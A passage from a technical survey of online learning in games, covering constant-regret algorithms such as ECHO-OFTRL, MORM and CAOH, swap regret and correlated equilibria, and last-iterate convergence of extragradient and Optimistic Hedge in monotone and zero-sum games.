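| 2025 | Optimistic Hedge that slows down players who do very well | n log²d log T |
| August 2026 | Forecasts of order n (ECHO-OFTRL) | n²¹ log⁴d |
| September 2026 | Forecasts of order n + 1 (HOOD) | n³ log²d |
| September 2026 | Optimistic Hedge | √n log d log T |
| September 2026 | Optimistic Hedge | constant in T, unknown in n and d |
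| September 2026 | Regret matching with a one-step forecast (MORM) | √n log d |
| November 2026 | Optimistic Hedge, two players | d log d |
| November 2026 | Optimistic Hedge, three or more players | exponential in nd for some games |
| Late November 2026 | Optimistic Hedge with adaptive steps (CAOH) | √n log d |

The big step in 2021 came from Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, who did not change the algorithm at all. They showed that payoffs under Optimistic Hedge are smooth at every order: the changes from round to round are of order η, the changes of those changes are of order η², and so on. They also sharpened the RVU inequality to

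Reg(T) ≤ (log d)/η + (2η/3)D − (η/3)V.

Here V is the sum, over all rounds, of the variance of the previous round's payoffs across the player's actions, with each action weighted by the player's current strategy. D is the same sum for the change in payoffs since the previous round. A player's regret is small if D is at most V/2 plus a small term, so the proof has to rule out payoffs that swing rapidly back and forth.

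Dagan and colleagues have a short proof of this. Over a window of about log T rounds, each action's payoff stays within 1/T of a polynomial in time of degree log₂T. In the middle of a window much longer than its degree, a polynomial changes little per round relative to its size, so D is small compared with V. The approximation errors of 1/T add up to a constant over T rounds. The proof needs a step size η of order 1/(√n log T), and because the regret contains the term (log d)/η, the bound still has a factor of log T. Ha (2026) had obtained the same √n log d log T bound two months earlier by a different method, in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*.

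### Forecasts of higher order

*Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) removed the dependence on T by improving the forecast. Optimistic Hedge predicts that the next payoff will equal the last one, so its error is the change in payoff between two rounds. A second-order forecast extends the line through the last two payoffs, so its error is the difference between successive changes, which is much smaller when payoffs vary smoothly. But when payoffs oscillate, the error can grow quickly with the order of the forecast. The second-order error is uₜ − 2uₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₂. The absolute values of its coefficients sum to 4, and at order n the sum is 2ⁿ.

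Their rule, ECHO-OFTRL, avoids this with running averages. It first takes an exponentially weighted average of past payoffs (measured relative to what the player earned), in which each round counts 1 − 1/n times as much as the one after it. It subtracts this average from the actual payoffs and averages the remainder the same way, continuing for n stages in total. The forecast is the sum of the n averages. The forecast error is again an n-fold difference, but a damped one that amplifies any oscillation by a factor of less than e, instead of up to 2ⁿ. With ten players, the largest factor is 1.67 instead of 1,024.

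Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) explain in *Constant Regret in General Games via Higher-Order Optimism* why the order of the forecast matches the number of players. One player's payoffs change because a second player moved, and the second moved because a third did. Each extra order of differences follows this chain back by one link. When a player appears in the chain again, its own movement credit covers the term. With only n players, some player must reappear after at most n links.

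ECHO-OFTRL also has to handle negative regret. Liu and colleagues do this with a technique from 2022, an extra variable λ between 0 and 1 that scales the player's strategy. The benchmark strategy can also be scaled, even down to zero, and regret against a zero benchmark is zero. The modified regret therefore equals the ordinary regret when that is positive and zero otherwise, so one player's negative regret cannot offset another's positive regret. The player in effect runs Hedge with a step size of η√λ, so a smaller λ makes the player adjust more slowly.

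The theorem bounds the sum of all positive regrets by

2¹¹² n²¹ (1 + log(d + 1))⁴,

at every horizon. Going from two players to three multiplies the bound by about 5,000, and doubling the number of players multiplies it by about two million. With three players and 10 actions it is about 7 × 10⁴⁵, so Hedge's ordinary √T guarantee is stronger for the first 5 × 10⁹¹ rounds. The step size in the theorem is about 10⁻⁴³ for this game. After a trillion rounds the players would still be playing almost exactly the uniform strategies they started with. Liu and colleagues made no attempt to optimise the exponents, and the result is best read as a proof that constant regret is possible, which had been open.

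Abbadi and colleagues soon obtained a smaller bound, of order n³ log²d. Their rule, HOOD, which they developed independently of ECHO-OFTRL, combines a forecast of order n + 1 with a similar brake.

Later in September, Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, showed that a forecast from one round back is enough for constant regret. They started from regret matching, which tracks how much better each action would have done than the strategy in use and favours the actions that are ahead. Optimistic versions usually add a forecast to these totals. Their rule, MORM, instead multiplies each action's weight by a factor that depends on its latest advantage, which leaves larger credits for movement. They also measured movement through the square roots of the probabilities. The usual argument squares a sum of n − 1 movements, which adds a factor of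 n, but squared distances between square roots add up over independent players. MORM can therefore use a step size of 1/(32√n) instead of one of order 1/n, and its regret is at most 96√n (2 + log d).

### Two players and three players

All these rules are more elaborate than Optimistic Hedge, and it was unclear whether Optimistic Hedge itself could achieve constant regret. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, proved that it can, for any number of players and actions, if the step size is small enough. The proof uses a 1967 algebra theorem that guarantees a certain finite relation among the differences but doesn't bound its size, so the size of the constant in the regret bound was unknown.

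In November Dagan and colleagues showed that the answer depends on the number of players. With two players and a step size η = c/d, for a constant c, each player's regret is at most (log d)/η + η, which is of order d log d. The proof looks at short windows of play. If player 2's payoffs were frozen during a window, player 1's payoffs would be ratios of sums of d exponentials in time, which cannot oscillate quickly. Player 2's payoffs do change, but only because player 1 changes its strategy, and player 1 does so only if its own payoffs differ between actions. The error from freezing is therefore small relative to V, and V offsets it.

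A third player breaks this loop, because players 2 and 3 can keep changing each other's strategies while player 1's stays fixed. Dagan and colleagues proved that for every step size up to some fixed limit, there is a three-player game in which some player's regret eventually reaches at least 2^(d/8) log d/(C₀d) − 1, where C₀ is an unspecified constant. With d = 400 actions, this is about 17 trillion divided by C₀. MORM guarantees regret of at most about 1,300 in a game of that size.

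The construction exploits a weakness of the forecast. Suppose player 3, the observer, has two groups of actions, A and B, and A's payoff advantage over B follows a four-round cycle. The second row shows how strongly Optimistic Hedge leans towards A in each round, as a multiple of η.

| Round of the cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of A | α | 0 | −α | 0 |
| Observer's lean towards A | 0 | 2α | α | −α |
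| Lean × advantage | 0 | 0 | −α² | 0 |

The observer leans towards A most strongly one round too late, when A no longer has an advantage, and still leans towards it when A is the worse choice. It loses a fixed amount in every cycle, while always playing A or always playing B breaks even, so its regret grows linearly. For an oscillation with angular frequency ω, the regret changes in proportion to 1/2 − cos ω. The forecast therefore helps if the cycle is longer than six rounds and hurts if it is shorter.

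Players 1 and 2 have to produce the fast cycle, but with a small step size η, two players can only oscillate slowly, with a period of order 1/η or more. Dagan and colleagues get around this with a cascade, in which the actions of players 1 and 2 are divided into blocks of eight. The probabilities in a block encode a point that rotates around a small circle in the complex plane. The payoffs of the next block depend on the square of that point, and squaring a complex number doubles its angle, so the next block rotates twice as fast. Starting from a period of 1,024 rounds, a cascade of nine blocks, or 72 actions, reaches a period of four. Each extra block of eight actions allows the step size to be half as large, which produces the exponential dependence on the number of actions.

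A player with a much smaller step size η avoids the cascade but learns too slowly. Its regret can reach (log d)/η − 1 even against fixed payoffs. Together, these cases give the lower bound. With more players the cascade can be longer, and the bound becomes exponential in nd.

This is a worst case that is sensitive to the starting point. The cycle does not attract every nearby starting point, so Dagan and colleagues have to adjust the payoffs to make the uniform starting strategies lead into it. The result is consistent with the log T bound, which uses a step size that shrinks as the horizon grows. But it does mean that for Optimistic Hedge in large games, the log T guarantee is more useful than the constant one at any realistic horizon.

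### Adaptive step sizes

The lower bound depends on a fixed step size. At the end of November, Ha and Luo showed that a simple adaptive one avoids it. In their variant, CAOH, player i uses the step size 1/βᵢ, where

βᵢ = √(β² + (R̂ᵢ/Λ)²), β = 128√n, Λ = 16(1 + log d),

and R̂ᵢ is the player's "soft regret" so far. Soft regret compares the player with the best fixed strategy after charging that strategy for its distance from uniform play. With three players and 10 actions, βᵢ starts at 222. If the player does so well that its soft regret falls to −20,000, βᵢ rises to 439 and the player learns at half its former speed. It seems odd to slow down a player because it is winning, but this limits how negative any regret can become, which was the obstacle to bounding each regret separately. Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina had introduced the principle in 2025.

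The rule needs soft regret. Ha and Luo prove that if it uses ordinary regret instead, the learner's regret can grow linearly. Poor results slow the learner down, so it keeps playing the actions that caused them.

Ha and Luo prove that if all players use CAOH, no player's regret ever exceeds 5120√n log d. This matches MORM's bound up to constants. CAOH also runs efficiently in extensive-form games such as poker, where players make several decisions in sequence and the number of complete plans is enormous. It is not known whether MORM can do the same. Ha and Luo developed CAOH in discussions with ChatGPT 6 Pro, which also produced the first proof of the main theorem.

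The next table gives the proved bounds for three players with 10 actions, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the number of rounds after which each bound is better than Hedge's √(T log d/2).

| Rule | Bound on regret | Rounds before it beats Hedge's bound |
|---|---|---|
| HOOD | 44,000 | 1.7 billion |
| MORM | 715 | 440,000 |
| CAOH | 20,400 | 360 million |

So constant regret does not always guarantee faster convergence. To guarantee a CCE error of 0.01 in this game, MORM needs about 72,000 rounds and Hedge only about 11,500. For an error of 0.001, MORM needs fewer rounds than Hedge, 715,000 against 1.15 million. Actual play may converge much sooner than these guarantees imply under any of the rules.

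### Swap regret and correlated equilibrium

*Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) describes the CCE as a fairly crude relaxation of Nash equilibrium and adds that a strategic opponent can manipulate players who keep only their external regret small. Players with small swap regret resist this manipulation, and their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium.

The standard way to achieve small swap regret, due to Blum and Mansour, is to run d copies of an ordinary no-regret learner, one for each action. The copy for action a proposes a strategy to play instead of a, and its payoffs are weighted by the probability that the player plays a. The player then picks a strategy that stays the same when each action's probability is redistributed according to its copy's proposal. The player's swap regret is the sum of the copies' external regrets.

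Bounds on swap regret have improved at about the same pace as those on external regret. In 2020 Chen and Peng reached a correlated equilibrium at a rate of T^(−3/4). *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games* (2021) extended the smoothness argument of Daskalakis and colleagues and improved the rate to 1/T, up to powers of log T. *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2022) lowered the bound on swap regret from log⁴T to log T. According to *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (Pollatos and Marchesi, 2026), Tsuchiya reduced the dependence on T to √(log T) in August 2026, and Mai removed that dependence in September.

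These bounds grow polynomially with the number of actions, whereas the best bounds for external regret grow only logarithmically. This is a serious problem in sequential games, where each complete plan counts as an action. Some algorithms depend only mildly on the number of actions, but the number of rounds they need to bring average swap regret down to ε is exponential in 1/ε. Ignoring constants, that is about 22,000 rounds for ε = 0.1 and 500 million for ε = 0.05.

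Pollatos and Marchesi study an intermediate case, allowing only deviations that are linear in the player's strategy. For extensive-form games, they obtain regret of order n²M⁴ log T, where M is the largest number of final decision sequences of any player. For more general strategy sets given by linear inequalities, they obtain regret of order T^(1/3).

Their example shows how much the choice of deviations can matter. A student, who is either good or bad, sends one of two signals to a professor, and a mediator recommends signals to the student. The professor accepts the student if the signal is the one the mediator would recommend to a good student. A bad student who can react only to their own recommendation gets in half the time whatever they do, so they have no regret. But if they can ask the mediator what a good student should send, they can copy that signal and always get in. The linear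 deviations include this one, but the simpler deviations considered in earlier work on such games do not.

### What the fast rates require

Every bound below √T in this section assumes that players see exact expected payoffs. Abbadi and colleagues note that without them, information-theoretic lower bounds rule out constant regret except in very special cases. If a player sees only how its actions would have done against the moves its opponents drew, its payoffs contain new randomness in every round that no forecast can predict, like the coin tosses in the adversary's example. Learning is even harder with bandit feedback.

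The fast rates also assume that all players follow the same rule, with step sizes that depend on the number of players and often on the number of actions. This requires less than communication, but the players must still have agreed on something in advance. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2024), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, stress that the speed-up is limited to this "honest" regime, and study how regret grows as players depart from the rule. Some of the new algorithms still guarantee low regret when opponents don't follow the rule. CAOH keeps regret at order √(T log d) against any opponent, and MORM does the same with a safeguard on its step size that never takes effect while everyone follows the rule. Soleymani and Piliouras list no such guarantee for ECHO-OFTRL. Even a tiny regret doesn't account for how opponents would have responded to different play, which matters once they react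 to the past.

Finally, a CCE can be far from a Nash equilibrium. The two drivers who take turns are at an exact CCE, and each goes half the time. But if each independently went with probability one half, they would crash in one round out of four. Each driver's expected payoff would be −1, and either could gain 1 by always stopping. The CCE guarantee applies to the joint distribution of play over all rounds. The players' separate average strategies and their current strategies don't have to approach an equilibrium.

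*Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2022) shows that, with two players, a family of rules that generalises Optimistic Hedge converges either to a Nash equilibrium or to a strong CCE. In a strong CCE, every switch to a fixed action would make a player strictly worse off. The drivers are at a strong CCE, since always stopping would leave each of them worse off by 1/2 a round. The RVU inequality suggests why learners reach one of these two outcomes. With a suitable step size, the sum of the two regrets is at most a constant minus a multiple of the players' total squared movement. Players who stay away from Nash equilibria have to keep moving, so this bound keeps falling, and negative regret means that fixed actions would have earned less. Learners who are not approaching a Nash equilibrium can therefore reach an exact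 CCE quickly.

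## How fast do learners reach a Nash equilibrium in monotone games?

Small regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, so researchers who want learners to reach a Nash equilibrium have to restrict the game, usually by assuming it is monotone. In monotone games, some simple independent rules reach a Nash equilibrium. How fast they do so depends on which strategies have to converge and on whether the bound may depend on the game. All rates in this section assume exact full-information feedback.

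### The monotonicity inequality

Put all the players' strategies into one long vector z. Let F(z) be the vector of the same length that contains, for each player, the gradient of that player's cost with respect to its own strategy, where cost means minus the payoff. Players who all follow their own gradients then move in the direction −F(z). A game is monotone if

(F(z) − F(z′)) · (z − z′) ≥ 0 for every pair of joint strategies z and z′.

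Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis (2020), in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games*, take this definition from a 1965 paper by Rosen. With one player and one variable, F is the slope of the cost function, and the inequality requires the cost function to be convex, meaning that its slope never falls as z increases.

Zero-sum matrix games satisfy the inequality. If A is the matrix of the row player's payoffs, then F(x, y) = (−Ay, Aᵀx). For two joint strategies that differ by u in the row player's part and by v in the column player's part, the left side is −uᵀAv + vᵀAᵀu, which is zero because uᵀAv and vᵀAᵀu are the same number. Zero-sum polymatrix games are also monotone. In these games, each player plays a separate matrix game against each neighbour in a network, and the payoffs of all players sum to zero.

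In matrix games, however, the two sides of the inequality are always equal. In a strongly monotone game, the left side is at least μ times the squared distance between z and z′, for some positive μ. A single learner minimising x²/2 has μ = 1, and every small gradient step brings x closer to the minimum. In a matrix game no positive μ works, and gradient steps can circle the equilibrium instead of approaching it.

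Chicken is not monotone. If the two drivers stop with probabilities α and β, then F = (6β − 5, 6α − 5). Monotonicity requires (F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≥ 0 for all x and y, but the left side is −12 at the equilibria x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1).

### Orbits and outward spirals

In a zero-sum game, the average strategies of no-regret learners converge regardless of the path the strategies take. Under Hedge, we can track that path with the relative entropy D(x\*‖x) + D(y\*‖y), which measures the distance from an equilibrium (x\*, y\*) to the current strategies (x, y).

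With infinitely small steps, the logarithm of an action's probability grows at a rate equal to the action's payoff minus the payoff the player currently earns. D(x\*‖x) therefore changes at the rate xᵀAy − x\*ᵀAy, and D(y\*‖y) at the rate xᵀAy\* − xᵀAy. Their sum is

xᵀAy\* − x\*ᵀAy.

If the equilibrium is interior, meaning that it gives every action a positive probability, all actions earn the same against it. Both terms equal the value of the game, and the sum is zero. The players stay at a constant distance from the equilibrium.

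Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved a result of this kind for the whole follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) family. These rules play the strategy that maximises total past payoff minus a penalty, which for Hedge is negative entropy. If the game has an interior equilibrium, then from almost every starting point the players return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often, even if they use different penalties. The same holds in zero-sum polymatrix games. If there is no interior equilibrium, their distance from equilibrium falls until they have in effect dropped the actions that no equilibrium uses, and then they circle among the remaining ones. They can settle only if the game has a unique equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Each player's average regret still falls like 1/t, so even very fast regret minimisation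 does not ensure that strategies settle.

Steps of a finite size make matters worse. One step of Hedge changes D(x\*‖x) by

log Σₐ x(a) exp(ηu(a)) − η Σₐ x\*(a) u(a),

where u is the payoff vector. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents, so the change is at least η times the rate in continuous time. Adding the two players' changes gives zero or more. Suppose that in matching pennies the row player shows heads with probability 0.6, the column player randomises equally, and η = 0.1. One round raises the distance from 0.0204 to 0.0206, or by 1%, the same percentage by which x² + y² grew in the xy game.

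*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that Hedge moves away from interior equilibria and towards the boundary, where some probabilities approach zero. It extends the argument to decreasing step sizes and to other FTRL rules. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) shows how fast this happens in a class of games that includes zero-sum matrix games with an interior equilibrium. The distance from the equilibrium grows geometrically as long as the players remain within any fixed distance of it.

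### Extragradient and optimistic gradient

Two old methods turn the spiral inwards. In extragradient, which Korpelevich published in 1976, each update has two stages:

1. Every player takes a trial step along its own gradient, from z to z½ = z − ηF(z).
2. Every player returns to z and takes the real step with the gradient from the trial point, so the new strategy is z − ηF(z½).

If strategies are probabilities, each stage ends by moving to the nearest valid distribution.

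With the payoff xy again, x minimising, y maximising and η = 0.1, the trial step from (1, 1) leads to (0.9, 1.1). The real step also starts from (1, 1) but uses the gradients at the trial point, so x becomes 1 − 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.89 and y becomes 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.09. The squared distance from the equilibrium falls from 2 to 1.9802. Every update multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴ = 0.9901, so after 100 updates the distance is about 0.61 of its starting value. With simultaneous gradient steps, it grew to 1.64 times its starting value.

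A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose there are no constraints, z\* is the equilibrium, and L bounds how fast F can change, so that the difference between F at two points is at most L times their distance. Expanding the square of the new distance gives

‖z − z\*‖² − 2ηF(z½)·(z − z\*) + η²‖F(z½)‖².

Replace z − z\* by (z½ − z\*) + ηF(z), which is the same vector. Because F(z\*) = 0, monotonicity makes F(z½)·(z½ − z\*) at least zero, so that term can only help. The remaining terms combine to

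‖z − z\*‖² + η²‖F(z½) − F(z)‖² − η²‖F(z)‖²,

which is at most ‖z − z\*‖² − η²(1 − η²L²)‖F(z)‖². For η below 1/L, every update therefore brings the players closer to every equilibrium. A plain gradient step uses F(z) in place of F(z½). Monotonicity then says only that the middle term does no harm, and the last term, +η²‖F(z)‖², pushes the players outwards.

Extragradient is awkward for independent learners, who would have to play the trial strategy in order to see its gradient. Golowich and colleagues show that a learner who alternates in this way can suffer regret that grows linearly against an adversary. Optimistic gradient, Popov's 1980 method, avoids the extra play by reusing the previous gradient:

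zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − 2ηF(zₜ) + ηF(zₜ₋₁).

The optimistic gradient method is the gradient counterpart of Optimistic Hedge, and it is a no-regret rule with suitable step sizes. On the payoff xy with a step size of η = 0.1, it reduces the distance to the equilibrium to about 0.61 of its initial value in 100 rounds.

### Rates with and without game-dependent constants

In the inequality for extragradient, the squared distance cannot fall below zero, so the squares ‖F(zₜ)‖² have a finite sum. In some round up to T, the size of F must therefore be at most of order 1/√T. This is a best-iterate rate. Turning it into a last-iterate rate requires a proof that F does not grow again afterwards.

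Golowich and colleagues did this for optimistic gradient in games without constraints, under an extra smoothness condition. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, removed the condition and allowed any convex set of strategies, as matrix games require. F need not be zero at an equilibrium on the boundary, so they track the "tangent residual", the size of F after discarding the directions that the boundary blocks. This residual never increases under extragradient. They found the proof with a computer program that searches for ways to write a polynomial as a sum of squares. The original version relied on an identity between polynomials of degree 8 in 27 variables. The residual needs a correction term for optimistic gradient, which they found with the same kind of search.

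The last-iterate rate of both methods is thus 1/√T, and Golowich and colleagues proved that it is tight for every rule that computes the next strategy as a fixed linear combination of the last few strategies and gradients. The payoff cxy, with a small constant c, shows why. Extragradient shrinks the squared distance by a factor of about 1 − (ηc)² per step. With η = 0.1 and c = 10/√T for a fixed horizon T, the distance after T steps is still about 0.61 of its starting value, as in the example above, which is the case T = 100. If the players can deviate anywhere between −1 and 1, the duality gap is c(|x| + |y|), which is of order 1/√T.

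In the same example, averages do better because most of the circling cancels. The players rotate by about 1/√T radians per step, or √T radians in all, so the average's distance from the equilibrium is of order 1/√T. Multiplying by c gives a gap of order 1/T.

The game in this lower bound depends on T. For any fixed c, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, which eventually beats 1/√T, but with c = 0.01 and η = 0.1, halving the distance takes 1.4 million steps. In general, the speed depends on the ratio of the weakest to the strongest interaction between the players. If the ratio is 0.01, the error falls by a constant factor about every 10,000 steps, up to a universal constant. In a strongly monotone game where μ/L is 0.01, about 100 steps are enough. *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods* (2019) recovers both kinds of linear rate, which Tseng had derived in 1995,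 from a single analysis. For matrix games, where strategies are probabilities, Wei and colleagues proved in 2021 that optimistic gradient converges linearly, but the number of rounds it takes to reduce the error by a constant factor can be exponential in the number of actions.

A worst-case bound can greatly overestimate how many updates an easy game needs. Suppose that both players in matching pennies start by playing heads with probability 0.6 and use extragradient with step size η = 1/4. The theorem of Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after about 307,000 updates, but the gap actually falls to 0.01 within 36 updates.

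The 1/√T barrier applies only to rules with fixed coefficients. Accelerated versions of both methods use "anchoring", which pulls each new strategy slightly back towards the starting point and weakens this pull over time. They reach a last-iterate rate of 1/T, and no method that uses only gradients can improve on that without constants that depend on the game. Adding a penalty that makes the game strongly monotone gives a gap of order log T/T, but only in the last round, and the players must know T in advance to set the penalty's strength.

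### Why Optimistic Hedge can be slow

The last iterate of Optimistic Hedge also converges in zero-sum games. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved this in *Last-Iterate Convergence* without giving a rate, and Wei and colleagues added a linear rate for games with a unique equilibrium. Because the regret of Optimistic Hedge and the convergence of its average strategies depend only logarithmically on the number of actions, many researchers expected that a better analysis would give a last-iterate rate as good as optimistic gradient's.

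*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) proved that no such analysis exists. Its counterexample has two actions per player. The entries below are the row player's losses, which equal the column player's gains, when the paper's parameter δ is 0.01.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

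At the only equilibrium, the row player chooses row 1 with probability 0.990 and the column player chooses column 1 with probability 0.495. Both players start at probability 1/2, and play then goes through three stages.

- Column 2 pays the column player much more than column 1 at first, so the column player moves towards column 2. That makes row 2 expensive, and the row player moves towards row 1 until it plays row 1 more than 99% of the time.
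- Column 1 is now the better choice, but by at most δ per round, because 0.51 − 0.50 is all it can gain. The column player needs a number of rounds of order 1/δ to get back to its equilibrium strategy. In each of these rounds row 1 does better than row 2, and the row player's running total records a longer and longer lead for it.
- Once the column player passes its equilibrium strategy, row 2 becomes the better choice. The row player still has to work off the accumulated lead, which takes another 1/δ rounds or so. Meanwhile the column player goes on moving towards column 1 and overshoots by a constant amount.

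At the end of the third stage, the duality gap is above a constant that does not depend on δ. The players then start another, smaller cycle, and they eventually converge. But however large T is, a small enough δ produces a game in which the gap is still above that constant at round T or later. So no bound that depends only on T and the number of actions can both hold for every game and go to zero as T grows. In simulations with δ = 0.01, the probability of row 2 fell below e⁻⁵⁰, and Cai and colleagues had to compute with 1,000 digits of precision.

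Optimistic gradient avoids the overshoot because it stores only the current strategy and recent gradients. When the row player reaches the boundary, the step to the nearest valid distribution discards any further lead for row 1, so the player starts to return as soon as row 2 does better. This is the sense of "forgetful" in the title. FTRL rules are slow with entropy and with several other standard penalties, including the squared length of the strategy vector. The result covers fixed step sizes, but the 2024 paper conjectures that decreasing ones do not help, and its experiments with adaptive steps show the same cycling.

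This contrast matches experience with poker programs. Regret matching corresponds to an FTRL rule, and its variant regret matching⁺ corresponds to gradient descent. The two have similar regret guarantees, but regret matching performs much worse in these programs.

Optimistic Hedge comes close to equilibrium in some rounds. In 2025 Cai and colleagues found that in games with two actions per player, its best iterate has a gap of order T^(−1/6). The average gap over all rounds, which is the expected gap of a round picked at random, has no polynomial rate.

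Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues improved the best-iterate rate to about T^(−1/2), again for two actions per player, in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (May 2026). They also explained why convergence is slow. In every round, optimistic Hedge lowers the relative entropy that plain Hedge raises, but the decrease nearly vanishes when a player puts almost all its probability on one action. An equilibrium close to the boundary forces the players to spend many rounds in that region. For games with a unique interior equilibrium, they proved that the linear rate's exponential dependence on 1/δ is unavoidable, where δ is now the smallest equilibrium probability.

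The results also depend on how one measures distance from equilibrium. In some games, the players' strategies stay far from equilibrium throughout a long horizon, although the duality gap becomes small in some of those rounds. When payoffs are nearly equal, a player can be far from its equilibrium strategy and have almost nothing to gain by changing.

### Playing the average

Since the average strategies of Optimistic Hedge converge quickly, a learner might simply play them. The difficulty is that Hedge needs to know how each action would have done against the opponent's current Hedge strategy, and if both learners play averages, neither sees that. In 2025 Cai and colleagues noticed that a learner can work it out. Their reduction, A2L, runs any learning rule internally and does the following in round t:

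1. The internal rule proposes a strategy xₜ.
2. The player plays the average of x₁, …, xₜ and sees a payoff vector ūₜ.
3. The player computes uₜ = tūₜ − (u₁ + … + uₜ₋₁) and passes it to the internal rule.

Each learner plays the running average of the strategies its internal rule has produced. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so a learner can calculate what an action would have earned against the opponent's latest internal strategy. For example, if an action earns 0.4 in round 1 and 0.5 in round 2, then 0.5 is the average of 0.4 and the payoff against the opponent's second internal strategy, which must be 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. By induction, the internal rules receive exactly the payoffs they would have received by playing each other directly. An average-iterate rate for the internal rules is therefore a last-iterate rate for the strategies actually played.

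With Optimistic Hedge as the inner algorithm, the gap in a two-player zero-sum game is at most 2(log d₁ + log d₂)/T at every round T, where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of actions. With 10 actions each, the gap is below 0.01 from round 922 onwards. Each player also loses only an amount of order log d log T in total compared with playing the best action in every round, which is a much harder standard than the best fixed action.

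Every player has to use the reduction, although a player whose regret grows suspiciously fast can switch to an ordinary no-regret rule. The reduction does not work in general games with three or more players, because payoffs there depend on products of the opponents' strategies, and the average of those products is not the product of the average strategies. Polymatrix games are an exception. The reduction also brings back the problem of averaging neural networks. Step 3 multiplies any error in ūₜ by t, which makes the version for bandit feedback much slower.

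The table collects the rates for two-player zero-sum matrix games, omitting constant factors. In the last two rows C depends on the game.

| Rule | Strategies that converge | Gap after T rounds | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Average | √(log d/T) | 1999 |
| Optimistic Hedge | Average | log d/T | 2013 |
| Extragradient, optimistic gradient | Current | polynomial in d, times 1/√T | 2022 |
| Accelerated optimistic gradient | Current | polynomial in d, times 1/T | 2023 |
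| Optimistic Hedge inside A2L | Current | log d/T | 2025 |
| Optimistic gradient | Current | exponentially small in T/C | 2021 |
| Optimistic Hedge, unique equilibrium | Current | exponentially small in T/C | 2021, sharpened 2026 |

### What monotonicity supplies

The proof for extragradient used monotonicity only once, to show that F(z)·(z − z\*) is at least zero at the trial point. In a monotone game, this inequality holds for every joint strategy z and every Nash equilibrium z\*. The players' combined gradients therefore never point away from z\*, so a suitable update can reduce the distance to z\*.

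Conversely, any z\* that satisfies the inequality for all z in a monotone game is a Nash equilibrium. For each z, the inequality is a linear condition on z\*, so every point on the line segment between two equilibria also satisfies it. The set of equilibria is therefore convex. Players do not have to choose between separate equilibria, and an extragradient update that approaches one equilibrium does not move away from another.

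Linear convergence is possible in some games that are not monotone. In a harmonic game, a weighted sum of all players' gains from all their possible deviations is zero at every outcome. In matching pennies at heads–heads, for example, the row player would lose 2 by switching and the column player would gain 2. Harmonic games can have more than two players, payoffs that do not sum to a constant, and sets of equilibria that are not convex. They are generally not monotone, but they have an interior equilibrium z\* for which F(z)·(z − z\*), with a suitable positive weight for each player, is zero at every z. In October 2026 Lazarsfeld and colleagues used this to prove that the current strategies of optimistic FTRL rules, including Optimistic Hedge, converge linearly to an equilibrium in harmonic games that satisfy a mild regularity condition. The constants depend on the game, so convergence is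 still slow in the slow examples above.

General games offer neither property, and allowing strategies that react to past play usually destroys monotonicity too, because payoffs are then no longer linear in each player's strategy. In chicken, the point halfway between the two pure equilibria, where each driver stops half the time, is not an equilibrium. Gradient learners move away from the mixed equilibrium, as Singh and colleagues showed, and extragradient does not help. If one driver becomes slightly more cautious near this equilibrium and the other slightly less, a gradient step with η = 0.1 multiplies the deviation by 1.6, and an extragradient step multiplies it by 1.96. The trial step that stabilised matching pennies therefore makes the drivers move away faster. Each step towards one pure equilibrium then takes them further from the other.

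## What does it cost to see only one's own payoff?

The rates for monotone games hold when each player sees the expected payoff of all its actions. Under bandit feedback, a player sees only the payoff of the action it played. In two-player zero-sum matrix games with this feedback, the average strategies of independent learners still approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T, but the best rate for the strategies they actually play is T^(−1/4) in mean square.

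The guarantee for average strategies again comes from a regret bound. EXP3, the standard bandit learner, runs Hedge on estimated losses. After each round, it divides the observed loss by the probability of the action it played, and records zero for every other action. If an action has a loss of 0.5 and a probability of 0.1, the estimate is 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. The variance of these estimates grows as the probability shrinks, so the variant EXP3-IX adds a small constant to the probability before dividing. If both players use EXP3-IX with 10 actions each and losses between 0 and 1, the regret bound that Fiegel and colleagues use in their 2025 paper implies that the gap of the average strategies after T rounds is below about 264/√T, with 95% confidence.

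### One bandit learner

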